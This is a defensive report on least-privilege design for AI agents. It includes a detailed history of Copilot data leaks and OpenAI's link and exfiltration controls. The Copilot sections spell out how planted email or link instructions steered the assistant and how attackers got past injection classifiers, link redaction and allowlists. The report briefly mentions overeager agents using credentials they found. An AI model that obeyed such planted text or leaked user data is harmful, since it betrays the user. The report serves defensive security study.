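# Permission models and least-privilege design for AI agents with access to user data

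## Permissions, content guardrails and human approval: what each one does

An AI agent, or assistant, is a language model that can call tools, such as a mail account, a file store, a browser or a command line. A person asks for something in ordinary language, and the agent works through the steps on their behalf, using their data. An agent that can search a mailbox and send messages can deal with a morning's email, but it can also send private messages to the wrong people.

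Designers have three main ways to limit that danger. A content guardrail checks text entering or leaving the model. It can be training, instructions to the model, or a filter, which is a separate classifier that flags or blocks suspect text. A permission is a rule in software outside the model that fixes which data the agent can reach and which actions it can take. Most permissions are deterministic controls, meaning they give the same result every time and do not depend on a model's judgment. An approval prompt pauses the agent before a proposed action until a person allows or refuses it.

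To see the differences, suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise today's mail. Eleven of the twelve messages are ordinary, but the other, from a stranger, tells the assistant to collect private messages from the mailbox and send them to an outside address.

### From a request to a tool call

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, describes the mechanism as a loop. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the required format for each tool's inputs. The model receives this list with the user's request and responds with a tool call, which is a structured request, in this case to list the messages that arrived today. The model cannot carry out the call itself, so ordinary software runs the operation on the mail server, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model may then ask to open the first message, and then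 the next. The loop ends when the model produces a reply instead of another tool call.

The software that runs these calls needs a credential, usually an access token, which lets it act on an account within a stated scope (the data and actions the token covers). If the scope includes reading, deleting and sending, the model's calls to do any of these will work, whatever caused them.

That makes the tool call a natural place for a check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that software should decide separately whether to allow each call, rather than rely on a broad credential from the start of the session. It also points out that an inbox is awkward because the agent needs authority to read it, and outsiders can put text in it.

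### One stream of text

Once the twelfth message has come back as a tool result, it sits in the same conversation as the user's request, and nothing in the model's design enforces a difference between them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says that there is no "data" or "instruction" inside a language model, only a next token (a word or part of one) to predict.

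Prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in content that the agent reads, to make it serve someone other than the user. The programmer Simon Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), recalls naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form reaches a database and runs there as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. David C considers the comparison dangerous because a language model has no separate channel for data, and prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix.

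Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, gave the point a mathematical form. A model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and a given token gets the same vector whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Suppose a detector must look at one such vector, or at one of the model's later internal states, and guess whether it came from a trusted source, with both answers equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

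P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the trusted and untrusted distributions lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap at all). At a distance of 0.9, the best possible detector still errs 5% of the time. For the raw vectors some overlap is certain, because instructions and mail share a vocabulary. For the later states, which also reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it, so that part of the impossibility result is conditional. Nor does the theorem put a figure on the error in any real product. Its practical value lies in the designs that escape it, one of which is an external policy engine: software outside the model that decides whether a tool call may run.

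Other researchers are trying to train the missing distinction into the model. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a format that puts each instruction and each piece of data in its own labelled block. Training teaches the model to carry out only the instructions named in an explicit call, and some training examples include up to three competing instructions as distractors. These labels may well make injection harder, but the same network reads both the labels and the content, so by Pant and colleagues' argument they can't guarantee protection.

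### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Computer security had least privilege as a remedy for programs with too much power long before language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) included it in a list of eight design principles that teachers still use. Levchenko (2017) reproduced the original page in *CSE 127*, a university security course. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder named protection against accidents and errors as its first benefit, before protection against deliberate misuse.

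Two other principles on the list support least privilege. "Fail-safe defaults" means starting from no access and listing what to allow. An omission from that list usually shows up at once as a refusal, while an omission from a list of forbidden things lets something through and may go unnoticed for years. "Complete mediation" means checking every access to every object. The paper's glossary also includes an ancestor of the approval prompt, the "prescript", a rule that creates an opportunity for human judgment before access. For the mail summary, least privilege means the right to read today's messages, but not to send or delete messages or open last year's.

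*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a program with broader permissions than it needed overwrote a company's billing records. Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, let users run a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the billing records. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permissions and let the output overwrite the records.

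Hardy found it hard to say which part was at fault. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the extra right. The problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and had no way to specify which it was using for a particular write. A program in this position is called a confused deputy, and someone with less authority can steer it into misusing the authority it holds. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, so a user without a ticket for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it.

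The compiler's directory-wide right is an example of ambient authority, which applies automatically to whatever a program does. In the most familiar case, a program has all of its user's rights. A mail assistant signed in as its user has ambient authority over the whole account. If the stranger's message manipulates the assistant, the mail server receives a valid request from the right account and has no basis for rejecting it.

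David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers could fix Hardy's compiler by making it keep its two authorities separate, but nobody can reliably do the same for a model that reads the user's words and the stranger's words as one text. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A stranger has no right to send mail from the user's account, so an assistant shouldn't have that right while it reads the stranger's mail.

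Agents do not reliably keep to the minimum privileges a task needs, so someone has to remove the tools that exceed them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) observes that agents reach resources through access controls built for people and conventional services. It also cites a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, even though a less privileged tool would have been enough.

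### Attacks, overreach and honest mistakes

Planted instructions are only one source of harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about a safeguard for the company's coding agent, describes two others that need no attacker. An overeager agent pursues the user's real goal further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what its action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. Anthropic lists a misaligned model, one that pursues its own goal, as a fourth possibility, but wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice.

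An assistant asked only to summarize a mailbox might delete some newsletters to be helpful, or leave out a hospital appointment because it mistook the message for advertising. A filter that looks for planted instructions would not prevent either mistake, since the mail contains none. A read-only permission prevents the deletion but not the omission, because the assistant can still misread the message.

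### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison traced the danger of data theft to a combination of three capabilities, which he called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instructions, fetch private data and send it to someone who should not have it, a step called exfiltration. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks, and said the vendors had usually responded by blocking the route through which the data was sent out.

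Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the observation into a design rule and credited Willison as an inspiration. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

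An agent that needs all three should run only with human approval or some other reliable means of validation. Meta gives the example of a mail assistant, which could accept mail only from trusted senders (dropping A), work without sensitive data (dropping B), or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (restricting C). An agent may also change its configuration partway through, for instance by browsing the web and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

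The two ideas differ mainly in the last property. Willison's trifecta concerns theft, so it counts only ways of getting data out. Meta's C also covers changes of state, such as deleting files or making payments, which do damage without any data leaving. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025) that Meta's scheme treats A with C as safe, although an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without touching private data. The objection seems right. In Meta's example of that combination, the mail assistant can do little harm, but this is due more to the test environment it runs in than to the combination itself. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the things it does not cover.

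### Three protections against the same message

Suppose first that a filter sits between the mail server and the model. It scores each of the twelve messages, and if it flags the hostile one, software can withhold that message or attach a warning. If the filter misses it, the filter provides no further protection. A cautious filter may also keep a legitimate message out of the summary. For example, an IT notice telling staff to forward suspicious mail to a certain address looks rather like an injection.

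If the assistant instead has read-only permission for today's mail and no filter, the model reads the hostile message and may well follow it, producing one call to search older mail and another to send the results. Both calls fail because the token covers neither action. The message can still distort the summary, perhaps by making a fraudulent invoice look urgent. Willison also warns that loading an image or clicking a link can send data to an outside server, so a read-only mail token is not enough if the program that displays the summary fetches remote images. The restriction also prevents the assistant from sending replies when the user asks for them.

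With an approval prompt, the assistant can send messages, but only after the user approves each one. A user who asked for a summary and is asked to approve an email to an unknown address has good reason to refuse. This works as long as the prompt shows the recipient and the contents and the user reads them, but people who face many prompts tend to stop reading them (approval fatigue). The prompt also appears after the assistant has already read the data. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that drafts replies to customers, where approval can hold back the message but "does not undo the sensitive read", and the data may still leave by another permitted path.

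### Expected loss and the two error rates

A simple model puts these protections on one scale:

Expected loss = harmful attempts × miss rate × loss within the agent's reach

Guardrails lower the miss rate, or false-negative rate, which is the share of harmful items or actions that a check lets through. Permissions lower the loss an agent could cause, which is close to what OpenAI calls the "effective blast radius", the harm still possible with security controls in place.

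In an invented example, 100 hostile messages reach a mailbox in a year, a filter misses 5% of them, and each success costs the user $1,000 in stolen data. The expected loss is 100 × 0.05 × $1,000, or $5,000. A better filter that misses 1% reduces the loss to $1,000. Keeping the first filter and making the assistant read-only, so that the worst outcome is a misleading summary that costs $20, reduces it to $100. With read-only permission and no filter, the expected loss is $2,000, so the filter is still well worth having in this example.

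An approval prompt adds another check on the same path. If a person wrongly approves one in five harmful requests, the first filter and the prompt together miss 1% of harmful requests, provided they fail independently.

The model holds the number of attempts and the miss rate fixed, but an attacker can change both. With a 5% miss rate, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). This is why Willison calls 95% detection a failing grade in web security, where attackers can keep trying. Attackers can also raise the miss rate by studying the defence. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar cites tests by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all 12 of the injection defences tested. A miss rate measured on a fixed set of old attacks may therefore be of very little use to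 a buyer. Attempts are also becoming more common. McKerchar reports a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, though the best-known attacks on agents were still researchers' demonstrations.

The formula also leaves out the drawbacks of safety measures. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items or actions that a check blocks. It matters a great deal because most mail is harmless. If one message in 1,000 is hostile, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate will block about ten ordinary messages for every hostile one it could catch. Making a given classifier stricter lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. Permissions have a similar drawback when they refuse something the user wanted.

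### The case for guardrails and the case for permissions

The argument for guardrails is that they can take context into account. A user's request to forward an itinerary to a sister and a stranger's planted request to forward it to a thief produce the same kind of tool call. A simple mail permission must either allow both or block both, whereas a model that reads the conversation can often tell them apart. Permissions also take a lot of work to maintain. Anthropic describes its sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks a program can reach, as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. McKerchar puts little trust in filters but has seen pilot projects fail because the agents could do too little, and OpenAI warns that obstructive controls push people towards less governed tools.

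Confidence in model-based checks has grown. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in most Claude Code plans. Auto mode scans incoming content for injections, but it relies mainly on an action checker, a model that judges the agent's proposed actions rather than the content the agent has read. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", though the supporting evaluations were still to come.

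Permissions work even when the model makes a mistake. If an agent's token does not allow it to send messages, any attempt to send one fails, whether the cause is an attack, overreach or a blunder. OpenAI recommends using models to review agents' actions, but says that advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. Permissions cannot control how an agent uses the access they grant. McKerchar notes that an agent that legitimately holds secrets and has internet access can leak those secrets from within a sandbox.

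The mail summary is an easy case because it requires no sending. The user loses almost nothing with a read-only permission, and designers can add a filter to keep the summary accurate. An assistant that answers strangers' mail using the user's private files is a harder case because it needs all three of Meta's properties to do its job. Its designers can ask the user to approve every reply, rely on a model to catch bad ones, or look for finer permissions that follow each piece of data through the task, as the research design CaMeL does.

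## Microsoft 365 Copilot: repeated data leaks past content filters

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that Microsoft sells to organisations and builds into Outlook, Teams and its other office software. Employees use it to draft emails, summarise documents and search company records. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that more than 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024.

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers disclosed five named attacks on Copilot products that could each send a user's private data to an outsider. Microsoft has fixed the flaws behind all five, and the researchers report no real victims. The attacks are still useful evidence about guardrails because Microsoft had several in place and the researchers bypassed them each time.

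EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the enterprise product, while Reprompt and CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, a consumer assistant.

### What Copilot can reach

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the organisation's data for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search runs through Microsoft Graph, a common interface to that data, and covers the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

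Copilot can retrieve only what the user already has permission to open, so a junior employee can't use it to read the finance director's mail. The permission check runs outside the model, and none of the five attacks bypassed it.

Copilot can search whatever its user can open, which is much more than any single task needs. Suppose an employee asks when Thursday's supplier meeting starts. The answer is in one calendar entry, but Copilot can also search, say, 40,000 emails, 9,000 shared files and several years of chats. The organisation gave the employee all that access because years of varied work require it, and it relies on the employee's judgment about what to do with each document. It can't rely on the model's judgment, because a stranger's email may be steering the model.

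Taler (2026) writes in *SearchLeak* that because Copilot works with the user's full Graph permissions, anyone who steers it "effectively inherits the victim's access to the organization's data". Taler's examples of what an attacker might find include login codes, salaries and acquisition plans.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, discovered EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The attacker is outside the organisation, cannot log in to Copilot, and can only send an employee an email, which the employee never has to open.

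The email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot about something at work. If the search retrieves it as relevant, its text is added to the model's context, the text the model works from, alongside internal documents. The planted instructions then lead the model to put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. When the answer appears, the employee's browser automatically tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker's server. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim only has to use the product normally.

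The first of several safeguards was a filter that Microsoft calls a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA) classifier, which is meant to keep planted instructions from reaching the model. Reddy and Gujral say it would have flagged a crude attempt, but the Aim Labs email looked like ordinary office correspondence. Many office messages tell people to do things, and the wording often doesn't show whether the sender wants a person or a machine to act. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real injections to train a classifier on, while an injection can take any topic, tone or language.

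The researchers next had to get past link redaction, a rule that strips external links from Copilot's answers before the user can click them. The rule recognised only some of the ways to write a link or an image, so they used one it missed.

The browser then applied a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a page may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, so at first the browser refused the request. But the list had almost 30 entries, many of which covered whole groups of Microsoft addresses. The researchers found a service at one of these addresses that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted this approved service, which passed the stolen data on to the attacker's server.

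Copilot also normally cites the documents behind an answer, but the planted instructions suppressed the citation that might have led a suspicious employee back to the email.

Of these safeguards, only the XPIA classifier is a filter. Link redaction and the content security policy are deterministic controls, and they also failed because their scope was wrong. The redaction rule listed what to remove, so anything missing from the list got through, the weakness Saltzer and Schroeder saw in lists of forbidden things. The content security policy took the safer approach of listing what to allow, but it allowed far more than Copilot needed to display pictures.

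Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model draw on trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Ravia considers this a breach of least privilege, since an email from outside the organisation should not be able to act on internal documents. Ravia compares the model to an old kind of Unix program that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it, which makes Copilot another example of Hardy's confused deputy.

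Microsoft began repairs in the spring and deployed a full fix on its own servers in May 2025. The public advisory followed on 11 June under CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's number in a public catalogue of software flaws. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft said that customers had nothing to install and that there was no evidence the flaw had been exploited in real attacks. As far as Ravia knows, neither administrator settings nor user caution could have prevented the attack before the fix.

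Reddy and Gujral also describe two changes that Microsoft reportedly made. One extends the existing filtering by stripping certain links and embedded images from incoming external content. The other gives organisations options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. The second change is closer to a permission, but it makes Copilot less useful for tasks that combine external and internal information. For example, an employee who asks how a supplier's latest offer compares with the internal budget needs Copilot to use both the supplier's email and the internal budget file.

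Willison (2025) regarded EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta. If that is right, repairing one link filter would not be enough to prevent further leaks, and more leaks did follow.

### The later disclosures

The next attack, Reprompt, came in January 2026 and affected Copilot Personal, which Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes as an assistant connected to a personal account and integrated into Windows and Edge. Unlike EchoLeak, it required the victim to click a link. The link led to Microsoft's real site and carried a ready-made prompt, which Copilot ran as if the user had typed it. A filter that scans mail and web pages for planted instructions would miss the attacker's text, because it came in as the user's own request.

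Copilot Personal had a safeguard that could remove sensitive data from the web addresses it fetched. Taler (2026) found in *Reprompt* that the safeguard covered only the first request. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase on the first attempt and sent it on the second. The attacker's server could then send further instructions based on the data it had already received, even after the victim closed the chat. According to Windows Central (2026), the researchers reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on 13 January 2026.

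According to the January disclosure, enterprise customers were not affected. Five months later, SearchLeak showed that the same kind of link worked against the enterprise product's search tool. Taler, who works for the security company Varonis, was surprised by this, given the additional guardrails that enterprise products supposedly have. Microsoft had made repairs to the consumer product in January, but a similar vulnerability remained in the enterprise product until June.

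SearchLeak also depended on two older kinds of weakness. Copilot had a sanitiser to make dangerous web code in an answer harmless, but it ran only when the answer was complete, and the browser had already acted on the code while displaying the answer piece by piece. The content security policy failed much as it had in EchoLeak, this time because it allowed Bing, and a Bing service would fetch an outside address. SearchLeak could also take more data than EchoLeak because it could trigger a new search of the victim's mail, calendar and files, rather than being limited to what was in Copilot's context.

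Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers in early June 2026, before the disclosure on 15 June, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

On 18 August 2026, Varonis disclosed another link that ran a prompt in Copilot Personal without the user's confirmation (*CoSnitch*, 2026). Copilot Personal users can connect other services, such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, and Copilot then holds an access token for each. In a test, the researchers' prompt retrieved the full text of an email containing a password. Varonis stresses that neither Gmail nor the token system was at fault. The user had agreed to let Copilot read the mailbox, and the mistake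 was to assume that every request to read it came from the user.

Another CoSnitch flaw affected Copilot's long-term memory. If a user asked Copilot to summarize a hostile web page, the page could plant an instruction that stayed active in later conversations until the user found and deleted it. Changing a password did not remove it. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* says the attack appears limited to the consumer product, although Varonis writes about the risk to businesses.

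The most recent case is ReLeak, which Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed on 3 December 2026. It consists of three zero-click attacks on the enterprise product and comes from the team that found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that all three begin with an unopened email, as EchoLeak did, and that Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of them. They differ in how the data leaves:

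- An image in Copilot's answer leads Bing to fetch an outside address that contains the data.
- Copilot saves an Office or PDF file containing a link, and Microsoft's background software later follows the link.
- Copilot runs program code in a sandbox that should have no network access, and the code reaches an outside server anyway.

Two of these routes depend on abilities beyond answering questions, namely writing files and running code. In Faisal's reading, each ability Microsoft added to Copilot also gave data a new way out. Bing was already on the list of allowed image sources that Ravia published in 2025, and SearchLeak used a Bing service in 2026, yet Microsoft closed the Bing route in ReLeak only that November. Microsoft seems to have fixed particular services while leaving the general weakness (an approved service that will contact any address) open elsewhere.

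| Attack | Product | What the victim did | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Clicked a link | August 2025 | 13 January 2026 |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Clicked a link | By early June 2026 | Early June 2026 |
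| CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) | Copilot Personal | Clicked a link, or asked for a page summary | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, code sandbox (CVE-2026-78501) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, saved files (CVE-2026-124132) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
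| ReLeak, Bing image (CVE-2026-124115) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 |

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes further flaws in the enterprise and consumer products, since patched under CVE-2026-24299.

### Exploitation and Microsoft's response

The researchers or the press said they knew of no real attacks using EchoLeak, Reprompt, CoSnitch or ReLeak. The accounts of SearchLeak describe only the researchers' own demonstration. Varonis and Cato sell security products and would have a commercial reason to publicise a real theft, so their not reporting one is some evidence that none occurred.

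It doesn't settle the question, though, because outside researchers cannot inspect Microsoft's logs, and these attacks are hard to spot even for someone who can. Varonis says the outgoing request in CoSnitch looked like Copilot's normal requests for web pages. Microsoft is much better placed to check, and Ravia cites the company's confirmation that EchoLeak affected no customers.

Microsoft's statements, as researchers and journalists relay them, are mainly about fixes, which run on its servers and require no action from customers. Every user therefore gets a fix at once, an advantage over software that each customer must update. But customers have little information to judge whether Microsoft has closed one leak route or a whole class of them. In *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, TechRadar could not establish how the company had fixed CoSnitch.

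Microsoft was also slow to fix the flaws. EchoLeak stayed open for about four months after it was reported, Reprompt for about five and CoSnitch for about eight. In ReLeak, Microsoft closed the sandbox flaw, which it rated critical, in 28 to 50 days and the Bing route in 87 to 109. Until each fix, only the remaining safeguards and attackers' ignorance of the flaw protected users.

### Repeated attempts

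Even a much better injection filter would leave Copilot exposed to persistent attackers. If the filter misses 1% of attacks, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but an attacker can raise it back to about 63% by sending 1,000 emails, which costs almost nothing.

Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker's chance of getting through can be higher or lower than 63%. For example, a filter that always catches 99 styles of hostile message and always misses the hundredth has a 1% miss rate in a test with equal numbers of each style. An attacker who sends the same blocked message 100 times never gets through, while one who has found the hundredth style gets through every time.

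The same blind spot exists wherever the filter runs. If 1,000 organisations each received one hostile message and the filter missed 1% of them independently, about ten attacks would succeed. If all the organisations received the same message, either none or all 1,000 would succeed. An attacker who picks a message style at random would still average ten successes, but a careful attacker can test messages on their own account first and send one that works.

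Reprompt shows an even simpler dependence between attempts. Copilot's safeguard worked on the first request but not the second, so a test with only one request would have counted as a success for the defence. CoSnitch shows how much an attacker can learn from failed attempts, which would not happen if the attempts were independent. The Varonis researchers asked Copilot why certain things were impossible, and the technical explanations in its refusals pointed them to the weakness.

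Stacking several safeguards has the same problem. Suppose three layers each stop 90% of attempts. If an attacker has to get past all three at once by luck, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If the attacker can see which layer stopped an attempt and keep whatever worked against the earlier ones, each layer takes ten tries on average and the whole set takes about 30. Ravia's account of EchoLeak closely follows this second pattern, with each solved stage staying solved. The team first got past the injection classifier, then found a leak that needed a click, then one that needed no click but was blocked by the content security policy. After that it found a relay that worked only if the victim accepted an invitation, and finally one that didn't require this.

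Fixed tests miss all of this, as the adaptive attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests of October 2025 showed.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Attacks are rare, which limits how strict a filter can be made after it misses one. If 100 of a million incoming messages are malicious, a filter that detects 99% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 99 malicious messages and 9,999 harmless ones.

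| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are real, so about 99 of every 100 are false.

The effect of these false alarms depends on what happens to flagged messages. If Copilot ignores them automatically, it answers questions without using about 10,000 legitimate messages, and some of its answers will be wrong for no reason the user can see. If security staff review them, they read roughly 100 harmless messages for each attack and will probably start to skim. For half the alerts to be real, a filter that still catches 99 attacks could flag only about one in 10,000 legitimate messages.

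An operator under this pressure has good reason to set the filter leniently, which especially helps messages that resemble normal business mail get through. EchoLeak's email was such a message, and a filter strict enough to catch it might also have caught many real requests from customers, accountants and lawyers.

### What filters and narrower permissions could have done

Filters are still useful. They take little compute to run on every message, require no decisions from the user, and stop the attacks that most people would try first. Someone who copies a well-known injection from the internet will probably fail against Microsoft's classifier. EchoLeak took a specialist team and a chain of separate discoveries, partly because the easy versions no longer worked. If 95 of 100 attackers only copy old attacks, a filter that stops those 95 has prevented most of the harm, although it may do little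 against the other five.

Several of the flaws also had little to do with AI. Taler calls two of SearchLeak's three parts classic web security bugs. One was the sanitiser that ran too late. The other was server-side request forgery, in which a trusted server fetches an address the attacker chooses. That kind of bug has been known for more than a decade. EchoLeak and the Bing attack in ReLeak also used a trusted server as a relay. A better injection filter would not have removed the relay, so the next message to get past the filter could still have used it.

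Narrower read permissions would not have stopped the leak either, though they would have made it much smaller. If Copilot had been able to read only the calendar when answering a question about a meeting, an attacker could still have sent calendar entries out through Bing. Fixing these bugs required ordinary web engineering, namely sanitizing the answer before the browser displays it and removing from the approved list any service that will contact an arbitrary address.

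Taler argues that every link in the SearchLeak chain was necessary, so fixing any one of them would have stopped that attack. This also explains why the leaks kept coming back, since a fix to one link could leave the others usable. Faisal reports Cato's complaint that Copilot still could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. While that remains true, an attacker who finds a new way to get data out can still use untrusted content to give Copilot instructions.

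Permissions could stop the attack earlier, but would make Copilot less useful. Reddy and Gujral recommend that Copilot never combine mail from external senders with a user's internal documents in one prompt. They also suggest labeling external text and telling the model not to follow instructions in it, but this still depends on the model complying. Enforcing the separation in software would be more reliable, but would also prevent Copilot from comparing the supplier's offer with the budget. Varonis recommends that Copilot Personal users connect only the services they actively use. If a user never connects Gmail, Copilot cannot leak their Gmail messages, even if its filters fail.

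## ChatGPT: blocking the routes by which data can leave

Copilot kept leaking data because Microsoft closed particular routes and researchers found others. OpenAI faces the same kind of attack on ChatGPT, which can browse the web, run code and connect to services such as Gmail. OpenAI has two main controls on these routes. Safe Url checks a web address before ChatGPT opens it, and Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, turns off many of ChatGPT's external connections.

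### Planted instructions as social engineering

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains the reasoning behind these controls. An early prompt injection could be as simple as adding a direct command to a Wikipedia article, and models often obeyed. Newer models are less likely to obey such commands, so attackers have turned to the social engineering that fraudsters use on people, inventing a believable reason for the request or claiming that someone has already authorised it.

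OpenAI's example is a 2025 email that outside security researchers reported to the company. It looked like a colleague's follow-up about staffing paperwork, with the harmful request among ordinary office tasks. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's mail for information about new employees. That is a bad result for a mail assistant, but it covers only one email and one user request that happened to suit it, so it is a poor guide to how often attacks succeed in general.

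Some security specialists recommend an "AI firewall", a filter between the agent and the outside world. OpenAI says these filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, if an email says that the finance director has moved a deadline to Friday, a filter can't determine from the email alone whether that is true.

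OpenAI therefore wants systems that limit what a deceived agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker acts for the company but deals with strangers, some of whom lie about a missing refund or make threats. The company gives the worker rules but expects that someone will eventually fool the worker anyway, so its software caps the refunds each customer can receive, which limits how much the company can lose to any one of them.

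The comparison works better for money than for private data. A company can decide how much it is willing to lose in refunds, but leaking a single sentence from a medical record may give an attacker everything they wanted, and the leak can't be undone. The closest equivalent to a refund cap for data is a limit on where the agent can send it.

OpenAI still relies heavily on the model's judgment. It says most of the attacks it knows about fail because safety training leads the model to refuse, though it gives no refusal rate. It also expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but accepts that using one won't always be feasible or affordable.

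### Sources and sinks

OpenAI decides where to put the limits using source-sink analysis, a method from traditional security engineering. An attack needs both a source, which is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link, calling a tool or sending information to a third party.

eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) recalls an attack that shows the two parts clearly. In September 2025 the security company Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak against Deep Research, a ChatGPT function that gathers material from many places and writes a report. The source was a malicious email in the user's Gmail account. The sink was the agent's ability to contact an outside server, which it used to send private information from the inbox without the user's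 knowledge.

A designer could remove the source by keeping the agent away from strangers' email, but then the agent could not research the inbox. Removing the sink altogether would stop it from using the web. A third option is to narrow the sink, so that the agent can still make web requests but cannot easily put the user's data in them. Willison similarly concluded that the route by which data leaves is the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to restrict without making the system far less useful.

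OpenAI's stated goal is that dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive information should not happen "silently or without appropriate safeguards". This is weaker than preventing them, because a thief could still get a private detail if ChatGPT asked the user before sending it and the user agreed.

### Safe Url: checking an address before opening it

As in EchoLeak, an attacker can steal a private detail by getting an agent to load a web address that contains it, because the site's server commonly logs the address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites isn't enough to prevent this. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted site and finish at the attacker's, a weakness similar to one in Copilot's list of approved domains. A strict list also produces frequent warnings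 about harmless sites, which can cause approval fatigue.

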